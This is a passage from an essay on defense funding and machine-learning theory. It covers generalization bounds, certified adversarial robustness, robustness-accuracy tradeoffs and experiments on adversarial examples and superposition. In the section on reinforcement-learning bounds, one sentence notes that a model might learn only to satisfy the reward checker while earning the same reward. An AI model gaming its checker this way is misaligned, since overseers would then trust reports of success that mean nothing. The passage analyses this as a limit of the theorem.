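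One participant attributed the end of this period to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. This researcher said that earlier grants had paid for "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether the attitude was "show me the metrics", with the same tests every year. Other participants also named two DARPA program managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, as key figures, and according to a tribute to Wayne, the agency's priorities changed in the mid-1980s. DARPA may therefore have changed course more gradually than the first participant described.

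This steered researchers' methods more than their topics. DARPA had funded language technology before and continued to do so, but it changed how researchers had to show progress, which affected which approaches could survive from one year's test to the next. Some participants regretted the loss of riskier work. They blamed the evaluations' emphasis on immediate results for the neglect, until about 2011, of neural networks, which later took over the field.

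Many others welcomed the change. One said comparing results on shared tests "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Others thought measurement had helped the field give up methods that people liked for their elegance but didn't work well. The disagreement is partly about whether the steering was good, and people on both sides could agree that it happened.

Money was only one possible cause of the spread of shared tests. They also spread because statistical methods arrived from other fields and because the community had become too large to judge work by reputation. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Participants also described waves of research that needed no funder to start, in which one important paper led to dozens that applied its method to new tasks. The literature on adversarial examples grew in much the same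 way after 2013.

Interviews depend on memory, and 26 people are too few to show how common an experience was. Sireesh Gururaja and David Gray Widder co-wrote both this paper and, with Lucy Suchman, the study of defense solicitations, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence about DARPA. Still, this is the case closest to learning theory, because it involves the same agency and a neighboring part of AI.

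A yearly benchmark steers research away from worst-case theory. It measures average performance on examples that usually resemble the training data, which is close to measuring ordinary generalization, and a proof that covers every distribution or every attack earns no credit. In language research, DARPA's demand for evidence of progress seems to have favored experiments over elegant theory of any kind. Proofs earned no credit in GARD's scoring either.

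### How dependent computing is on defense money

Theorists were worried about military influence in the 1980s, the decade of Valiant's model. A committee of the theory group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, studied how federal money was shaping their field. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* reported that support from the four main federal sources had grown almost tenfold since 1976, to more than $500 million. In its preliminary report, the committee raised serious questions about the possible harm from the Defense Department's very large share. This is good evidence that theorists were concerned, but it doesn't measure how the money affected their research.

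In fiscal year 2024, the latest year with official figures, universities spent $2.6 billion of federal money on research and development in computing. The Defense Department supplied $1.15 billion of it, or 44%, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supplied 35%. These figures come from *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal office.

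A survey of the agencies gives a much lower share. The department accounts for 20% of the money that agencies committed to academic computing research that year (NCSES, *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*). Its share is 11% for basic research, where most learning theory presumably belongs (NCSES, *Federal obligations for basic research performed at higher education institutions*). It is 36% for applied research, which includes more than four-fifths of what DARPA committed to academic computing research (NCSES, *Federal obligations for applied research performed at higher education institutions*).

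| Federal money for universities, fiscal year 2024 | Defense share | NSF share |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on computing | 44% | 35% |
| Spent on electrical engineering | 60% | 18% |
| Spent on mathematics and statistics | 28% | 37% |
| Spent on physics | 22% | 28% |
| Committed to computing research | 20% | 60% |
| Committed to basic computing research | 11% | 81% |
| Committed to applied computing research | 36% | 27% |

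The spending figures include development work and the 20% figure does not, but this explains only part of the difference. NCSES's *Federal obligations for experimental development performed at higher education institutions* lists $287 million for computing from all agencies. Even if the Pentagon had supplied all of it, its share of the combined total would be only 34%.

The way agencies classify research by field may account for much of the rest. The Air Force reported committing $613 million to university research. It labeled $535 million of that engineering and less than $2 million computing. The basic research figures have no entry for the Army, although the Army Research Office makes grants to university scientists. The 11% figure is therefore probably too low for learning theory, whose researchers also work in mathematics, statistics and electrical engineering departments. The 44% figure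 may be too high, because it includes much work that is not theory.

Neither share is close to the 98% that Forman found for physics in 1954. His method would raise today's figures somewhat, because the Department of Energy inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. Counting all of that department's money as military would bring the military share of spending to 47% in computing and 55% in physics. But Forman's percentages were of all funds for academic physics, while the recent ones leave out money from companies, foundations and universities. Including that money would lower the Pentagon's current share.

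Companies play a much larger role in AI than they did in academic physics. 1953 was the first year that industry hired more new physics PhDs than universities did, but industry can't have funded much academic physics if the military supplied nearly all the money. Technology companies now spend far more on AI than the federal government spends on academic computing, and their employees wrote some of the founding papers on adversarial examples. Gururaja and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which many language researchers feared that private firms had too much influence on their field. A theorist who dislikes the Pentagon's priorities today has other sources of funding that few physicists had in 1954, although a corporate sponsor may have strong preferences too.

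Myers's price gives a rough idea of how many researchers a program like GARD could have moved. At $1 million a year each, the $10 million that the Pentagon requested for GARD in 2024 would move ten medical researchers by one standard deviation. If theorists are cheaper, and one with $150,000 a year also wants four times as much, each would need an extra $450,000. The same budget would then move about 22 of them, if DARPA spent nothing on software or testing. DARPA could afford many more people by choosing those who had already moved most of the way toward its topic. Their papers would acknowledge DARPA even though its money had barely changed what they worked on.

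## Theorems: what worst-case results prove and cannot explain

If defense money drew theorists into worst-case work, the harm to the study of ordinary generalization depends on whether worst-case theory can explain why trained models do well on new data. If it can, those theorists were still working on the supposedly neglected question; otherwise, they may have lost years they could have spent on it. Theorems are good evidence here because they can prove that a whole method of explanation fails in a particular case.

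### A bound of 15 on an error rate

Multiplying Hoeffding's bound for one model by the number of models, setting the result equal to a small probability δ and solving for the gap gives the standard uniform convergence bound for a finite class H:

√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Here |H| is the number of models and n is the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, training error and true risk differ by at most this amount for every model in the class at once.

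A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 15, and the choice of δ barely affects it. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, which theorists call vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 4.4 billion examples, yet networks of this size learn to classify small photographs well from 50,000. The VC dimension doesn't help, because for neural networks it also grows with the number of weights.

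The formula makes the same allowance for every setting of the weights, including the many that only memorize the training data. After a 2016 experiment in which networks memorized random labels, theorists looked for smaller classes containing only the networks that training tends to produce, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter tested two of the resulting bounds on networks that read handwritten digits. As they added training data, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, 16 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 3.3 and makes the bounds 6.6 times as large. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples, but a bound that gets worse with more data is a reason to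 doubt the explanation of learning behind it.

### Where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter then built an example in which no choice of a smaller class can help. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which always reveal the label, and many noise coordinates, which are unrelated to it. The classifier is linear and its weights start at zero. Training is a single step that adds each example to the weights if its label is +1 and subtracts it if its label is −1. The signal builds up over the examples because it always agrees with the label. The noise mostly cancels, but each training example leaves a trace of its own noise in the weights.

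Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. With the scaling in the paper, the scores in favor of the correct label are roughly these:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| A new example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is correct when the total is positive. It gets every training example right and errs on about 4 in 100,000 new ones, so it generalizes well. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and leave the signal and labels unchanged, the classifier gets every example in that altered set wrong.

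The noise is symmetric, so this mirrored dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A theorist proving a uniform convergence bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible datasets, but must ignore the same ones for every classifier. If δ is a tenth, the theorist ignores at most a tenth of datasets, and at most another tenth have a mirror image that the theorist ignores, so at least 80% remain together with their mirror images. In nearly all of these pairs, the classifier trained on one dataset has a true risk near 0 but misclassifies every example in the other. The bound must be at least as large as the gap between these two error rates, which is almost 1.

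Narrowing the class doesn't change this. Even if the theorist removes every classifier that training would never produce, and all the remaining ones have a true risk below some tiny ε, the bound can still be at least 1 − ε. The worst case pairs a classifier with a dataset it was never trained on, so it is irrelevant to how well training works.

The authors found the same effect in a real network, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes in 1,000 dimensions. Its error on new points fell steadily as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified essentially all of the moved points, even with about 60,000 training points.

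This negative result is compatible with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable in general, but can still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one source of data. The negative result covers only two-sided bounds on the gap, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

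### Two rescues

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied within the year. They proposed studying a simpler stand-in for the trained model and splitting the gap between true risk and training error into three parts:

- the difference in true risk between the model and the stand-in
- the stand-in's own gap between true risk and training error
- the difference in training error between the stand-in and the model

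Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. In the example above, a simple stand-in is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Uniform convergence works well for this stand-in because it has only a few weights left, and a direct calculation shows that its true risk is within 0.004 percentage points of the original's. Negrea and colleagues build their stand-in differently, by retraining on partly redrawn data, but they also apply uniform convergence only to the stand-in. Uniform convergence can therefore be part of an explanation, but something else has to account for the step from the stand-in to the real model.

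The other fix keeps the same model but compares only models that fit the data at hand perfectly. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach because the mirrored dataset causes a problem only because the classifier gets it wrong. The idea is old, since Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first formula also covered only rules that had made no mistakes.

Koehler and colleagues applied it to linear regression with more coordinates than examples, where many sets of weights fit the data exactly, random errors included. For every exact fit whose weights have length at most B, they proved that the expected squared error is at most about B²T/n, where T is the total variance of the input coordinates. The shortest exact fit has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* is the true set of weights and σ² is the variance of the random errors. Substituting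 this for B gives

(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²

When T/n is small and the variance is spread over many more directions than there are examples, this approaches σ², the lowest achievable error. At least in this setting, uniform convergence therefore fully explains why a model that has fitted noise can still predict well. The proof needs Gaussian inputs and a linear model, so it does not apply to deep networks.

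### Bounds that depend on description length

Theorists can also keep every model in the class but weight some more heavily than others. Before seeing any data, they give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H| in the bound. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that equal weights of 1/|H| give essentially the textbook formula. If the weights instead favor models with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is about k × ln 2 for a model that compresses to k bits.

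Suppose the million-weight network compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With the same 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap falls from 15 to about 0.24. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a real result of this kind for a network with millions of weights. Its error is at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 90% for guessing.

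Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Description-length bounds support much of this. They hold for every data distribution, so the older bounds were vacuous because they ignored which models training was likely to produce, not because they covered every distribution. But a description-length bound can help only if the trained model compresses. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example it doesn't, because the weights are full of leftover noise, and they prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, are nearly vacuous there too.

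*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to large language models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, for a total equivalent to choosing among about 45 tokens, compared with all 50,000 in the vocabulary for random guessing. The bound improves as models grow, partly because larger models lose less when researchers round off their weights.

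A non-vacuous bound can still be far from the measured loss, however. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss was 7.37 bits. That bound is only slightly below the 15.62 bits that random guessing gives, and it rises to 20.11 bits when calculated with less data.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got much closer to the measured figures. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for correct answers in four areas, including mathematics and programming. They then trained a second copy to imitate the result while changing very few numbers, and rounded off the changes. Their guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting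 model's accuracy. By their formula, the change that training made to the model must fit in less than a kilobyte in three of the four areas.

That kilobyte does not include the starting model, so the bound explains why the last stage of training generalizes but not why the far larger first stage does. The bound also applies only when new problems come from the same source as the training problems, unless labeled examples from the new source are available. A model that solves problems from the training source and one that has learned only to satisfy the checking program could earn the same reward and have the same bound, so the theorem cannot distinguish between them.

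Also, many of these guarantees apply to altered models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for Llama 2 applied to a version with weights rounded to two bits, not to the model people use.

Testing on fresh examples gives a better guarantee than these bounds do. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true risk within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, with 95% confidence. A generalization bound is meant to explain why the error is low, and these bounds do so by showing that trained networks compress well. It is still unclear why the networks compress well. Finzi and colleagues write that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low", and Wilson calls the stronger tendency of larger models toward compressible solutions an open question.

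### Training against the worst change

Adversarial guarantees begin from robust risk, the average loss after the worst allowed change to each input. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method looks for the weights that minimize this risk, which is a min-max problem. Training alternates between the two parts. To find the maximum, the computer repeatedly nudges each image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss, pulling them back whenever the change exceeds the size limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

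A formula gives the exact worst change to an input for a linear classifier, and training against that change amounts to penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a deep network, repeatedly nudging the input may miss the worst change, and the trained network has no guarantee of robustness.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee for a network of any size. Take any classifier f and define a new one, g, that answers by vote. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, ask f for its answer, and repeat many times. The most common answer is g's answer. With two classes, let p be the probability that f gives the winning answer. Then no change to x of length less than

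R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies.

The proof looks for the f that would help an attacker most. When the attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy images moves with it. All we know about f is that it gives the winning answer on a share p of the original cloud. The votes fall furthest if f gives that answer on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the attacker moving straight toward the boundary. Only the distance along δ then matters. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the move the winning answer's share is

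Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

Suppose f classifies an input correctly with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the input is then shifted by δ, that probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. If p is only 0.6, R falls to 0.13. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary would be a counterexample.

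Length here means straight-line distance over all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each. If the change is spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. Larger radii reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

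The certificate covers g, not f. Like other robustness certificates, it doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover changes larger than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left a 0.1% chance of error.

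The theorem also takes p as given and doesn't explain why f should recognize noisy photographs it has never seen, which is a question about ordinary generalization with noise added. The theorem's guarantee against an adversary depends on good average performance under random noise. DARPA excluded that kind of robustness from GARD in the same month that Cohen and colleagues posted their paper.

### The price of robustness

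In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but on new images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap between ordinary and robust generalization can be unavoidable.

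In this model, each of d coordinates averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, or the reverse, with a lot of noise. If d is 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, each coordinate alone is weak evidence. But a linear classifier that uses a single labeled example as its weights is almost always right, because on a new example the signal adds up to about 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,600.

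An adversary who changes each coordinate by 0.25 can move the score by slightly more than 10,000, because the weights are mostly noise and their sizes add up to about 41,000. That cancels the signal and leaves the classifier right about half the time. If the weights are instead the average of 100 examples, most of the noise cancels and the sizes of the weights add up to only about 10,100. The same attack then moves the score by about 2,500, which the classifier withstands easily.

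For an attack of fixed size, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy however large the data's dimension d is, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. This theorem holds for every learning method, but it depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, rounding the altered values to the nearest of these undoes the attack, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why early defenses did so well on them.

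More data would close the gap that Schmidt and colleagues found, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which it would not. In the paper's model, one feature agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%. Many other features are each only slightly correlated with the label, but together they predict it more than 99% of the time. An adversary limited to small changes can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, but can't flip the strong one.

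Attacked examples then look like the rare ordinary examples in which the strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features in those cases, so it fails under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

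Mangal and colleagues answer that there is no inherent tradeoff when examples with different labels are far enough apart that the allowed changes can't make them look alike. Both results are correct, because the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not separated this way. If Mangal and colleagues are right that real images usually are separated this way, the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from limited data and imperfect training. Whatever its cause, the loss can make a defended model the worse choice. In 2018, Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet model with a defended one and calculated that the defended model was better only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of its inputs.

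### Why large models might need their size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, began with a question about robustness and arrived at a possible explanation for why ordinary deep networks seem to benefit from having far more parameters than they need to fit their data. Suppose there are n examples with d coordinates each, with some random error in the answers. A model with about n parameters can usually fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke asked how many parameters a model needs to fit them smoothly, so that a small change to an input can't change the output much.

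They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For many kinds of data, scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1, they proved that a model with p parameters that fits the data more closely than the random error should allow must have, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, or d times as many as fitting the data does. For 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

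The proof uses the same multiplication as the bound of 15. A smooth function varies little over high-dimensional data, so the chance that one fixed smooth function matches the random errors in n answers is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers roughly exp(p) distinct functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of matching, p must be at least about nd/L². The method therefore produces an informative bound on how large networks need to be, even though its bound on how well they generalize is useless. Bubeck and Sellke also interpret their theorem as an improved generalization bound for smooth models.

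However, the theorem shows only that a smooth fit requires a large network. It doesn't show that the usual training finds such a fit, and large networks are still easy to fool. The theorem also applies only to models that fit the random error in their data. The language models that Finzi and colleagues study have 20 training tokens for every parameter and come nowhere near fitting that error, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument for large models applies better to the image classifiers of the 2010s than to today's chatbots.

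### Wrong question or useful detour

These theorems partly support the view that worst-case tools were aimed at the wrong question. A smoothing certificate would be just as valid for a network that had learned nothing useful. Theorists also spent years refining uniform convergence bounds for deep networks, and some of those bounds got worse as the data increased. However, those theorists were trying to explain ordinary generalization, which was the right question, but they chose a poor tool for it. Uniform convergence is no defense against doctored images, so the Pentagon's interest in adversaries can't explain their choice.

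Wilson's history supports the same conclusion. The description-length bounds that now work for large models rest on ideas published decades ago. If Wilson is right that generalization researchers overlooked those ideas, the delay came from within their field, and moving people out of robustness research might not have shortened it.

A few good examples support the opposite reading, that worst-case questions help explain ordinary learning. Bubeck and Sellke's result is the clearest. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that a learner can have enough data to be accurate but too little to be robust, which helps explain adversarial examples but not the accuracy. The main progress on ordinary generalization came from work on compression and on models that fit their data exactly, and neither required an adversary.

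Zico Kolter, who had DARPA money for one of the first robustness certificates in 2017, worked on both robustness and generalization. In February 2019, he posted both the smoothing certificate and the proof that uniform convergence can fail, working with different students on each. Bosch supported the first author of each paper. Kolter also co-authored the 2025 bounds for language models. His record may not represent the field, but an early defense grant for robustness did not end his group's work on generalization.

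## Experiments on classifiers: what robustness research revealed about ordinary learning

Theorists who sought better generalization bounds after 2016 were largely responding to one experiment. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on photographs whose labels they had replaced at random, so that one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". They expected training to fail, or at least to slow down greatly.

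### Networks that memorized random labels

Randomizing the labels hardly affected training. A network with about 1.65 million weights learned every random label in the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. On new images it was right 9.78% of the time, about as often as guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also made no training errors, but it was right on 85.75% of new images. Because the two networks had the same design, size and training method, an explanation of good generalization that refers only to those things would predict the same result for both, so it can't be complete.

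Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. It learned 95.2% of them, although they had not adjusted the training settings. They also replaced the photographs with random pixels. Networks began to fit these sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels, perhaps because random images resemble each other less.

These results ruled out several standard explanations. One relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models H can match labels chosen by coin flips:

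E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Here h(xᵢ) is a model's answer on the i-th of n examples, either +1 or −1, and σᵢ is a random label that is also +1 or −1. If the value is near 0, the class can't fit random labels, and training error must be close to true risk. If it is 1, the class can fit any labels, and the bound is useless. The experiment came close to measuring this value directly, and it was about 1. Another explanation, uniform stability, concerns how much replacing a single training example can change the trained model. It depends only on the training method, not on the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that generalized from the one that memorized.

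Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, didn't explain the difference either. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped training images together raised accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network generalized well without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained.

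The experiment let theorists easily test any proposed explanation by checking whether it gave different answers for the two networks. The debate that followed included Nagarajan and Kolter's negative result, the replies to it, and Wilson's argument that generalization needs no rethinking. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) continues that debate, starting from the same random labels.

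Zhang and colleagues posted their paper seven months before Mądry and colleagues posted their method of adversarial training, so the theory of generalization acquired its best-known puzzle just as robustness research took off. This timing counts against the claim of displacement but doesn't refute it. Both subjects could have grown while generalization grew less than it otherwise would have, and nobody seems to have counted how many theorists chose each one. Zhang and four coauthors did their work at Google or DeepMind, so the puzzle did not come from a defense program.

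### Pictures with the wrong labels

Robustness researchers had their own reasons to care about how networks ordinarily learn. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, lists security as one motive for the research. It also notes that small changes to the input can make a classifier with superhuman accuracy perform no better than guessing, or worse, which suggests that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

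In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for part of that difference. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change to the image. The classifier that tells vertical lines from horizontal ones by a faint difference in brightness depends on a feature that is useful but not robust. If we scale this feature to size 1, its correlation with the label is a perfect 1, but the worst change of 0.01 per pixel lowers that figure to −9.

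Ilyas and colleagues suspected that real photographs contain many such features, and they tested this with a training set that looks mislabeled to a person. For each training image, they chose a different class, altered the image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to that class, and changed the label to match. For example, a photograph of a dog might still look like a dog after the change but be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

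| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that version, every dog might be labeled "frog". A network that learned what a person sees in these images would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network instead got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 right, when guessing gets 10%. It must have learned patterns in the slight alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them, although people can't see them.

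This finding suggests that part of a classifier's accuracy on ordinary new images comes from cues invisible to people. Measuring accuracy alone could not have revealed this, because the visible and invisible cues agree on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples to make them disagree. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the original 95.3% accuracy depends on invisible cues, because the new network had to learn from images whose visible cues were useless or misleading.

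In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features instead. They built a training set containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness, so the fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. They concluded that we can't expect explanations of a network's decisions to be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on features that people can't perceive. That matters to anyone studying what a system has learned, even if no one is trying to attack it.

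The paper's acknowledgements name the National Science Foundation and several companies, including Microsoft and Intel, but no defense agency.

### Features, bugs or both

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but each reproduced the mislabeled-image experiment with new code. The dispute that followed concerned what the results meant.

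In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of features that people can see. A simple linear model using only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the version with random new labels. Goh compared this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result, and Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. The leak could therefore account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. On the version with fixed new labels, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that this version provided stronger evidence and that features people cannot see plausibly explained most of the accuracy of models trained on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed version largely to rule out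 such leaks.

Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that fooled one network but rarely fooled another trained for the same task (0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples). A network trained on these examples with their wrong labels classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. It learned nothing about real photographs from the alterations, so they appear to have exploited quirks of the network they were designed to fool.

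Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorized nearly all of 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every new image. When training was stopped early, the network was robust. Fragility can therefore come from the same memorization that Zhang and colleagues had demonstrated, which links the two lines of research.

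Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing the bugs in a model won't make it robust. This claim is weaker than the title of their original paper suggests, but the experiments support it. Another comment, by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, treated invisible features as one case of a wider problem, in which models depend on superficial cues that stop working when conditions change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small perturbations cover only a tiny part of that problem.

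*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) continues the argument by asking whether the invisible features are more broadly useful. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both explanations from the 2019 exchange and tries to separate adversarial examples that use fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

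### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. At each layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Networks can store many more features than that if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

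Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 100 other features. An ordinary picture that fully activates two of them adds 0.2 to the reading for "wheel", which the network can learn to ignore. A picture that activates all 100 at a tenth of full strength adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real wheel would. Few natural pictures contain that combination, so superposition does little harm in ordinary use. The same arithmetic applied to the classifier with 10,000 weights, where small changes did great harm only when they all pushed the output the same way.

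Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features appeared more rarely in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to fool, apart from one temporary dip. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a separate tool could break the network's activity down into features. The tool worked better on networks with more robust training.

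In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they did not show that it is necessary. When their artificial network had a separate dimension for each class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, they could predict which changes would fool it from how its features overlapped. Their account also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another. When correlations in the data forced different networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of the images that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to vary.

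The evidence from real photographs is less decisive. Altering a photograph of a truck so that a network classifies it as a car also changes the network's scores for unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. Stevinson and colleagues compared these side effects with the overlaps between classes. When they compressed ten classes into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was only 0.16. Compressing to two dimensions also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 89.3% to 58.7%, which is too low for practical use.

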